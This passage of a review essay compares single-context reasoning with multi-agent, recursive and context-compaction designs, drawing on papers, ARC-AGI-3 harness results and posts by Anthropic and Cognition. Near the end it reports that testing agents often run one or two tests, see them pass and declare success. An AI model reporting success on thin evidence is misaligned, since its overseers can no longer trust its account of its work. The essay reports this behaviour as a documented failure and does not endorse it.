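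The sequential design correctly answered 72 questions that the single chain got wrong. It considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single chain did, which sometimes led it away from the question and sometimes to an answer that the single chain never considered. If someone could always tell which of the two answers to trust, accuracy would rise from 33% to 39%.

### The Gemini exception

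Tran and Kiela write that above 100 tokens, the single context is always the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it, but their results contain a clear exception. On FRAMES with a budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66.0% right in the sequential design (95% confidence interval 64.0 to 70.6) and 60.0% in a single context (57.8 to 60.8). The intervals don't overlap.

This may be because Google's interface treats the requested thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. When Tran and Kiela asked for 100 tokens, the sequential design used 281 according to the interface, and when they asked for 500, it used 354. It therefore did nearly the same amount of thinking at both settings, with nearly the same accuracy (65.4% and 66.0%). With a single context, the reported token count rose from 84 to 494, and accuracy rose from 36.8% to 60.0%.

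That accounts for much of the reversal at 100 tokens. About half of the sequential design's lead in the average comes from this one combination of model and dataset. The exception at 500 tokens is harder to judge because the interface reported fewer tokens for the sequential design than for the single context, while the visible thinking text came to an estimated 620 tokens for the sequential design and 373 for the single context. Tran and Kiela consider neither count reliable, so it is unclear which system used more computation.

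The two open models give a cleaner comparison, since their average token use stayed within the limit at every setting. On their four rows, one context scores 32.5% against the sequential design's 29.4% at 500 tokens, and 35.2% against 30.3% at 10,000. At 100 tokens the sequential design still leads, but by only two points.

Debate may be another exception. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, it scored 45.8%, against 42.8% for a single context and 43.6% for a single context with a prompt that asked for more analysis. But according to the interface, debate used more than four times as many thinking tokens as the plain single context. The printed confidence interval for debate lies above both single-context results, but it runs from 46.1 to 47.7, which excludes debate's own score of 45.8. A few other intervals in the paper have the same fault, so checking whether intervals overlap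 is at best a rough test of whether the scores differ.

Tran and Kiela also ran several Gemini versions without a thinking limit. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest, scored 49.1% with a single context and 48.9% with the sequential design. The result supports the claim that dividing the question brought no advantage, but not the stronger claim that a single context is better.

### The data processing argument

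Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect their result. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context of a single agent, including its earlier reasoning, and M = g(C) the messages that a multi-agent system passes on after processing that context. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any. It follows that the lowest possible error rate for a predictor that reads C is no higher than for one that reads M. The proof is short: whoever has C can write the summary M and then answer exactly as the reader of M would.

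The theorem is correct, but it describes a predictor that makes perfect use of whatever it reads. Given the earlier expression ((7×8)+(12×5))−(9×4), such a predictor would write 80 at once, because the expression fully determines the answer. The messages "116" and "36" would give it no new information, but neither would a chain of thought, which the model also computes from the expression. If the inequality applied to real models in this way, thinking before answering would be useless, yet GPT-3 did far better on nested arithmetic when it wrote out its working.

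The inequality contains no term for computation. Although "116 − 36" contains less information than the full expression, a real model may solve it far more easily. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a closely related theorem about agents that all start with the same evidence, and adds that it doesn't establish whether debate or voting will do better at equal tokens, which only an experiment can show.

The argument also assumes that M depends on C alone. In a working system, each subagent reasons on its own and may write things that the single agent did not. It may also search the web and return evidence that wasn't in C. Tran and Kiela's workers had no tools, but most agents that people use for long tasks do.

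Agents that hold different evidence still have to share it and use it properly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open model on a task that gives each agent a different part of the evidence. After debating, the agents were less accurate than random guessing among the four options.

The argument still describes one kind of loss well. In the network intruder example, the subagent read the line about the password reset but reported only the print server, so M contained less information than C. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, or whether a model that reads everything would have noticed the line.

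### Damaged reasoning

Tran and Kiela recognise that models don't use their context perfectly. If the single agent effectively works from a damaged version of C, the inequality no longer favours it over a system that passes messages, and dividing the task could give better results. They tested this with Qwen on MuSiQue at 1,000 thinking tokens by deleting part of the text, masking it, replacing it with random tokens, or inserting irrelevant sentences.

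| Damage | One context (%) | Sequential (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% of tokens replaced | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% replaced | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The sequential design clearly outperformed the single context only when random tokens replaced 70% of the text. With masking, it led by about one point. With deletion or irrelevant sentences, the single context still did better at the highest level of damage.

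In these tests, the program damaged only the thinking that the model had just written, left the question intact, and then had the model answer from the damaged thinking. As the paper describes the procedure, the outputs that workers pass to one another stay clean, so the sequential design keeps an undamaged copy of its intermediate results and the single chain doesn't. That alone could explain why the sequential design hardly suffered. The experiment shows that it helps to store results where they won't be damaged, but it doesn't test whether a subagent handles a long, noisy input better than a single agent would.

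### Agents with tools

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which a model has to act, look at the result and act again. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5.

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs three subagents. In the decentralised one, three agents debate. The hybrid has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to each other. In the independent design, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The last column gives the range over the four teams, as a percentage of the single agent's average score.

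| Benchmark | Task | Single agent (%) | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8 | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | −11% to +5.6% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% to −39.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | −14.9% to −2.1% |
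| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | −19.2% to +1.7% |

The average change was −0.3%, but individual results included large gains and large losses. On Finance Agent, the centralised team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One subagent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations, and the orchestrator combined the findings. On PlanCraft, a single agent might look up the recipe for a wall, place six blocks and craft it. The centralised team split the task among three agents, but only the crafting agent's job was necessary. Of the other two, one researched the recipe and one checked an inventory that everyone could already see.

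Kim and colleagues say they matched the total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but other figures in the paper don't fit this. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centralised team took 27.7. The single agent was limited to ten iterations, while the team's three subagents could each make three iterations per round for up to five rounds, or 45 in all. The two had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens.

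The headline loss on PlanCraft is therefore more trustworthy than the headline gain on Finance Agent. The teams did worse on PlanCraft with both equal and larger budgets, which is good evidence against dividing this kind of task. The gain on Finance Agent may have come partly because the teams could read more sources. Kim and colleagues did not report results for a single agent with three or four times as many turns.

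### The 45% threshold and the error figures

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict how well a given design will do. Its best-known result is that more agents stop helping once a single agent gets more than about 45% of tasks right. Two terms produce this number. If A stands for the number of agents on a logarithmic scale and P for the single agent's accuracy, both in standardised units, they are

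0.040 · A − 0.236 · A · P.

The terms cancel when P is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 45%.

The coefficient 0.040 isn't distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and with the other coefficient held fixed at 0.236, that range alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, and there are only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the p-value for the 0.236 coefficient rises from 0.004 to 0.105.

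They nevertheless call this ceiling their most robust finding, because a term for single-agent accuracy passes the stricter test. But that term contains only P, so it shows that the other designs also tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well, without showing whether adding agents helps less on those tasks.

Some direct evidence supports a threshold. On the two programming benchmarks, the rule matched the outcome in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. For example, with a centralised team, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35% on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%. However, each score comes from only 20 tasks. A very low score on so few tasks is partly bad luck, so almost any second system will tend to look better, and the reverse holds for a very high score. Workbench also goes against the rule, since the single agent scored 62.9% there and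 the decentralised team still gained 3.5 points.

The paper's figures for error amplification, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a centralised team, are estimates, based on the logs of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks, the centralised team 54% and the single agent 53%. In the fitted equation, error amplification on its own has no detectable effect on success (p = 0.658). The independent design was also unusually weak because nothing checked or voted on its outputs, so the 17.2 figure is not an argument against separate attempts followed by a vote.

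The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in results that it wasn't fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of overhead, redundancy and error amplification add very little. Kim and colleagues report that the full equation picks the best design in 87% of held-out cases, but those cases come from the same six benchmarks.

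The equation did worse on newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, and each time it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best. The best team still raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. These gains are larger than most of those with older models on the same benchmark, so better models don't necessarily make teams pointless. But the benchmark rewards reading many web pages, and a team with more turns can read more of them. To separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra reading, someone would have to give a single agent the same number of searches and enough context to hold what it finds.

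## Inputs and histories too long for one context

A single agent's context can't always hold everything the agent finds. In one version of BrowseComp-Plus, each question comes with 1,000 documents, or 6 to 11 million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens. Even a text that fits may be too long to use well, because accuracy often drops long before the window is full, a problem researchers call context rot.

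### How early accuracy falls

In *Recursive Language Models* (2025, revised May 2026), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5 on three kinds of task, with inputs from about 8,000 to a million tokens. In the easiest, the model had to find one phrase or number in a mass of unrelated text, and it did this well even when the input was long.

The second task, OOLONG, is a long list of general-knowledge questions. The model must classify each one by the kind of answer it calls for, such as a place, a number or a person, and then report on the totals, so almost every line matters. GPT-5 scored 44% with 131,000 tokens, less than half its window. The third task, OOLONG-Pairs, asks for every pair of users whose questions meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the length. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on it with 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window.

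How much text a model can use therefore depends on the task. The last score probably makes the reading problem look worse than it is, because the answer to one of these questions is a list of thousands of pairs, and a model could understand every line of the input and still fail to write that list out.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions with increasing numbers of documents. GPT-5 did clearly worse with more documents, even when a search tool had picked them.

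### Keeping the input outside the window

A recursive language model is an ordinary language model inside a program that stores the input as a variable in an interactive Python session instead of putting the whole input into the model's context window. The program gives the root model the input's length and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, the session runs the code, and only the beginning of any long printout goes back into the model's context. This repeats until the model returns an answer.

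The code can also call a language model. In most earlier systems, an orchestrator had to write out every subtask in its own context, which limited how many it could delegate. Here the root model can write a short loop that sends out thousands of slices of the input. The replies are stored in variables, so neither they nor the final answer have to fit in the root model's window. In the standard version, a sub-call is a single model call that reads only what the code passes to it. With deeper recursion, a sub-call can have its own Python session and make further calls. The model decides how to split each input, unlike in a system built just for summarising books.

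In one published run on OOLONG-Pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B received 787 questions, each with a user's ID. It had to list all pairs of users who had each asked at least one question about an abbreviation or about a description or abstract concept.

1. The root model writes several blocks of code. The first ones print the start of the input and split it into 794 lines, a few of which are instructions.
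2. A loop sends out the lines in batches of up to 100. Each of the eight sub-calls reads one batch and the definitions of six categories, and returns a category for each question.
3. Ordinary code groups the categories by user and finds 131 users with a suitable question.
4. Another loop forms every pair of these users, 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 in all, and stores the list in a variable.

If the sub-calls had classified the questions correctly, the variable now held the right answer, but the root model did not return it. Over the next ten turns it checked the pairs and repeated the classification several times. When the program prompted it for an answer, it wrote one without using the stored list and got it wrong. The run cost $1.12.

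GPT-5 took a different approach to a BrowseComp-Plus question about the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The documents came to 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 guessed which Filipino dishes and places might be involved and used code to search for their names. It then had a sub-call read one promising document and used two more sub-calls to check the answer. This cost 8 cents, and the model never read most of the input.

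### What comes from code and what from recursion

Zhang and colleagues compared recursive language models with several other methods. One was compaction, which summarises the text whenever the context window fills up and continues from the summary. Another was CodeAct, an agent that can run code and make sub-calls but has the whole input in its context. OpenCode, a coding agent, can keep the input in a file. All the methods in the table used GPT-5, but the recursive ones used the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls, and GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries for compaction. Each cell shows the score out of 100 and, where available, the average cost per question.

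| Method | Code questions (23K–4.2M tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6M–11M) | OOLONG (131K) | OOLONG-Pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 24.0 / $0.13 | 0.0 | 44.0 / $0.14 | 0.1 / $0.16 |
| Compaction | 58.0 / $1.31 | 70.5 / $0.57 | 46.0 / $0.13 | 0.1 / $0.13 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 / $0.06 | 0.0 | 40.0 / $0.85 | 28.4 / $1.11 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
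| Recursive program, sub-calls off | 58.0 / $0.18 | 88.0 / $0.44 | 36.0 / $0.37 | 43.9 / $0.69 |
| One level of sub-calls | 62.0 / $0.11 | 91.3 / $0.99 | 56.0 / $0.43 | 58.0 / $0.33 |
| Three levels | 58.0 / $0.15 | 92.0 / $0.51 | 58.0 / $0.51 | 76.0 / $0.39 |

On the first two tasks, nearly all the gain comes from code and selective reading. Storing the input in a variable raised the score from 24 to 58 on questions about code and from 0 to 88 on BrowseComp-Plus, while one level of sub-calls added only three or four points. OpenCode scored even higher on BrowseComp-Plus, which suggests that the gain there comes from keeping the input outside the context window, whichever program does it.

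Recursion matters more when the model has to interpret every line. On OOLONG, the version without sub-calls did worse than a direct prompt because it had to rely largely on keywords, which don't reliably show whether "What is a tonne?" calls for a number or a definition. Adding sub-calls raised the score by 20 points. On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone scored 43.9, and three levels of recursion added 32 points.

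These differences come from small samples. OOLONG had 50 tasks, so the 12-point lead of one level of sub-calls over a direct prompt is six tasks. OOLONG-Pairs had only 20 tasks. The recursive method also cost about three times as much as a direct prompt on OOLONG, and the comparison doesn't include a vote over several direct attempts at the same price. This omission matters less on OOLONG-Pairs, where voting could hardly help a direct prompt that scores 0.1. The compaction scores on these two tasks are not very informative, because the inputs fit in the window and didn't need to be summarised.

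Recursion also helped Qwen3-Coder much less. One level of sub-calls added about five points on each of the two OOLONG tasks but lowered the score on the code questions from 66 to 56. With three levels, its OOLONG score fell from 48 to 32, though it did better on BrowseComp-Plus. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and with deeper recursion the sub-calls made them too. It also sometimes made hundreds or thousands of sub-calls for a simple task where GPT-5 made about ten. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports similar problems with redundant sub-calls, broken output formats and very high token use.

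The recursive method brings little benefit for short or simple inputs. A direct prompt worked just as well for finding a single phrase, and the recursive method did consistently better only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct one, but the average cost was higher because the model struggled in a few runs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose many parts depend on one another. These problems are difficult because they require long reasoning. In some runs, the researchers added hints on how to split up the problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

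| Method | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Direct prompt with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the recursive method did much worse than a direct prompt in maths and computer science. The hints fixed this, but they were a detailed procedure written by people. In this procedure, the root model lists the parts and their dependencies, sends each part to a sub-call with the results it needs, and checks every answer before using it. Even then, the direct prompt with its own version of the hints did better in maths. GPT-5.2 was less reliable at finding a good decomposition than at carrying one out.

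Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 of Qwen3-Coder's recursive runs, after removing failed runs and correcting common mistakes in how the larger model returned answers. Qwen3-8B's scores on the four benchmarks rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast. The researchers focused the training on the root model's job, because a sub-call is much like any other question to a language model.

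### One line of reasoning with less memory

A model can also fill the window with its own reasoning. Even before the window is full, a chain ten times as long needs roughly a hundred times as much computation for attention.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes each possible remedy as a rule Π that selects what the model reads at the next step from x, everything it has written or received so far. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reads everything, so Π(x) = x. A sliding window keeps only the latest text. In recursion, the model reads only the text that belongs to the current subproblem. Compaction is another such rule and the simplest way to continue a single line of work beyond the context window.

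Compaction limits the length of the context, but the summary may omit something the model will need. A model that summarised the network logs too early could lose the line about the password reset, which the subagent's report also left out. Compaction is particularly unsuited to tasks like OOLONG, where nearly every line affects the answer.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, restart the context at fixed intervals. Their method, Delethink, works as follows in the main experiment:

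1. The model reads the question and reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, the program clears the context. It puts back the question, the first hundred or so tokens of the reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens.
3. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the program repeats the second step.

Five rounds allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, although the model never has more than about 8,000 of them in context. Meyerson and colleagues specified what the model should carry over for the Tower of Hanoi, but nobody does so here. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, so the model has to learn to write down, near the end of each chunk, what it will need later.

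In theory, making the reasoning S times as long multiplies the computation by S instead of S², and the memory needed stays constant. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and an average of 94,000 thinking tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that training would take 7 months on one H100 processor, compared with 27 months for ordinary long reasoning.

With a budget of 24,000 tokens, the model trained with Delethink did at least as well on maths contests as one trained to keep its whole chain of thought. It also continued to improve when it could think for longer than in training, while the other model levelled off. Several existing models kept most of their accuracy under these restarts before any extra training. On such problems, much of the earlier reasoning in a long chain seems to be unnecessary for later steps. This may not hold for a task that needs more than 4,000 tokens of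 notes.

*InftyThink* (2025) carries a summary from one segment of reasoning to the next instead of raw text. The model reasons for a limited length, summarises its progress, and starts the next segment with the question and that summary. To create training data, the researchers cut existing reasoning chains into pieces and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarise each piece. *InftyThink* claims that the total reasoning can exceed the window while each segment stays within a fixed limit, which avoids quadratic growth in computation. Aghajohari and colleagues objected that a hand-made dataset restricts the model to one pattern of reasoning. A successor, *InftyThink+* (2026), uses reinforcement learning.

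In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) had a model erase the working of each subproblem once it was solved. The model writes one marker when it opens a subproblem, another between the working and the result, and a third when it is done. If C is the earlier context, T the working and A the result, the program then makes the replacement

C, T, A → C, A.

In the sum from the first section, the model could work out (7×8)+(12×5) and keep only 116. Subproblems can contain other subproblems, and the model can likewise keep only the result of each.

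While it works on a subproblem, the model can still see C, unlike a subagent that receives only a short question. If it reads something that bears on the larger question, it can include that in the result. Anything it leaves out is lost once the working is erased. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes combining this kind of erasure with a separate memory that the model can consult.

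PENCIL also has the strongest theorem, which shows that it can simulate any Turing machine. The number of tokens it writes grows with the machine's running time, but its longest context grows only with the memory the machine uses. An ordinary chain of thought keeps every step, so its context grows with the running time too. Many computations take far more steps than they need memory, and for these PENCIL's context can be far shorter. Like the earlier theorems, this one doesn't cover training, but training succeeded in a small test. A transformer with 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens solved 97% of Einstein's puzzles, in which the player uses clues to deduce who lives in which house. The test doesn't show that a general-purpose model would correctly choose what to erase in a research project.

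### The same model with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official harness, the software that connects a model to the games, lowered its models' scores. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

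OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result. But François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings of this kind if all users can use them and testers report them clearly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him on this.

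In September, ARC Prize itself tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on its semi-private games. With the standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The other harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for each level of reasoning effort.

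| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, provider's context management (%) | Cost, standard (thousand $) | Cost, provider's (thousand $) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

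The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Better context handling also saved tokens, with the provider's harness using 49% fewer overall on games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the provider's harness with reasoning effort set to none still beat the standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points.

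That row also makes the gap harder to explain. If the model did little private reasoning at that setting, it had little to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses may have mattered more. But ARC Prize changed the two features together, as OpenAI had done, and neither published separate scores for them.

The comparison also can't separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of a familiar setup. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, so the standard harness differs from their training conditions. A model trained to write its own notes might lose much less performance under that harness. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, which a short summary may capture more easily than the state of a large software project. The result doesn't show whether dividing the work among subagents would help, because the two harnesses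 differ in what the model can remember from earlier in the same game.

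## Subagents in deployed systems

Both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses ran a single agent, a model that uses tools in a loop and decides what to do next after each result. Several commercial products let an agent hand parts of a job to other agents, each with its own context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes in detail one such product, which answers research questions by searching the web and the user's documents.

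1. The lead agent thinks about how to approach the question and saves its plan outside the context window, so that the plan survives if the history grows beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It writes a brief for each subagent.
3. Each subagent starts in a fresh context, searches, judges what it found, and adjusts its next search.
4. The subagents send back their findings. The lead agent combines them, and starts more subagents if something is missing.
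5. A separate agent goes through the finished text and matches its claims to sources.

Each subagent thinks before its first search and again after every result. The product therefore combines explicit task decomposition across agents with chain-of-thought reasoning within each one.

A subagent depends heavily on its brief because it can't see the lead agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that the brief has to give the objective, the answer's format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. Early lead agents wrote briefs like "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

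The lead agents were also bad at judging how many subagents they needed, and some started 50 for a simple question. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the prompt: one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. People therefore supplied part of the decomposition, as they did with the hints for recursive language models.

### What the research system gained

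With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic didn't publish the two scores, so the gain could be from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the team succeeded by dividing the search. This task is easy to divide because each company's board can be looked up independently, and the lead agent only has to combine the lists.

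The team also used more computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says that these systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

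The 80% figure shows only that higher token use went with better results, though Anthropic takes it as support for spreading work over several context windows. Anthropic reported no run in which a single agent used as many tokens as the team. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 also improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

### Reasons other than accuracy

Dividing the work can save time. The lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each uses several tools in parallel. Anthropic says these two changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, compared with its early agents, which searched one step at a time.

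Seven months later, in January 2026, the company described the benefit differently. According to Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, the main advantage of parallel agents is thoroughness, and they often take longer overall than a single agent. Both claims can be true because running subagents in parallel is faster than doing the same searches in sequence, but a single agent usually does fewer searches. Anthropic put the token use of multi-agent systems at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent for equivalent tasks.

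The lead agent in the 2025 system also had to wait for the slowest subagent to finish before it could continue. In the meantime, it couldn't redirect the subagents, and they couldn't coordinate with each other. If one subagent had read the line about the password reset in the network logs, the others would have kept working without that information.

Subagents also keep irrelevant text out of the lead agent's context. Anthropic gives the example of a customer support agent that has to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the fault. A subagent can read it and return the 50 to 100 tokens that the lead agent needs. Anthropic recommends using a subagent when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text and it is clear what to extract. It is clear for an order's status and date,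 but not for the search for the network intruder.

### Conflicting decisions

A day before Anthropic's 2025 account, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argued that parallel subagents make the result fragile. Suppose an agent has to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros, and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

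Copying the original request into both briefs would help, but Yan thinks it isn't enough. In a real project, the lead agent has usually talked with the user at length and looked through many files before it divides the work, and any detail in that history can change what a subtask means. He therefore recommends sharing the full history.

Even that doesn't solve the problem for agents that work at the same time. Both could read the same history and still choose different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Every action includes small decisions that nobody wrote down, and two agents may make them differently. This can happen even when each subagent does its own job well and reports it accurately, unlike the losses described earlier, where a subagent read something important but left it out of its report.

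Yan's default was one agent working in a single continuous context, with a second model compacting the context for very long tasks. He admitted that this compaction is hard to get right.

The essay has no controlled test, and the game is an invented example. But Yan also describes a problem that many products had in 2024, including Devin. Large models were bad at producing edits in the right format, so developers had them describe each change in words and used a small model to rewrite the file. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description. By 2025, a single model more often decided on the edit and made it in one step. Kim and colleagues measured losses when teams fixed software bugs, which also fits Yan's argument.

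The two companies disagreed less than the title of Yan's essay suggests. Anthropic also considered most coding tasks a poor fit for multi-agent systems because fewer of their parts can run in parallel. Yan approved of how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used subagents in June 2025. The subagents answered questions about the code but usually wrote none, and the main agent didn't work in parallel with them. A lead agent can compare conflicting findings from two search agents before it acts, but conflicting choices by two coding agents are already written into the program.

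### One writer with several helpers

Ten months later, Cognition had changed its position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that some multi-agent systems now work in practice, as long as only one agent at a time makes changes and the others advise. He still considers loose networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

His best example is code review. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. Yan says this works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's context. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does by reading it, and may question an instruction that the coding agent followed. Its context is also short, while the coding agent's may be filled with hours of work. Devin then decides which findings to act on, using its knowledge of what the user wanted.

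Yan doesn't give figures for a reviewer that shares the coding agent's context, or for a coding agent that uses the same number of tokens to check its own work. The bug counts show that the review is useful, but not how much of its value comes from the fresh context.

In a second, less successful pattern, Cognition let its small, fast model SWE-1.5 consult a stronger model when a task became difficult. SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough at recognising when it needed help or what to ask. Passing on its full context with a broad question worked better than sending selected parts of the context. The arrangement worked well when both models were strong and each could hand over the work that the other did better.

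Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large job among other copies of Devin. At first, managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had limited context on, and wrote as if the other copies had the same context they did. A copy that discovered something important didn't pass it on by default, which Yan attributes to training that never required such messages. The arrangement is also in tension with his single-writer rule, since several copies may write code for the same project. There is less tension if each copy has a separate part, such as one of a dozen services affected by a migration.

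Anthropic's position also changed. In January 2026, it wrote that some teams had spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked as well. It advised developers to start with a single agent and to divide work by the context it requires, not by role. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The agent that writes a feature should therefore also write its tests. Two agents can separately build the visible part of a website and the server behind it if they have a fixed agreement about the messages between the two parts.

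Anthropic makes an exception for agents that check work, because an agent can test a program without knowing how it was written. It mainly warns that these agents tend to run one or two tests, see them pass, and declare success, so the brief has to require the full set of tests.

By May 2026, Claude Code could also run dynamic workflows, which Anthropic's documentation describes as scripts that Claude writes for a particular task and that direct many subagents at once. They resemble recursive language models, in which code also starts the sub-calls. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* explains that planning and executing in one context works well for many coding tasks but can break down when the tasks are very long or highly parallel.

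### Porting Bun

The largest documented use of these workflows is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, and many of its crashes came from mistakes in managing memory. Rust catches many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised the translation with about 50 workflows over 11 days in May, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

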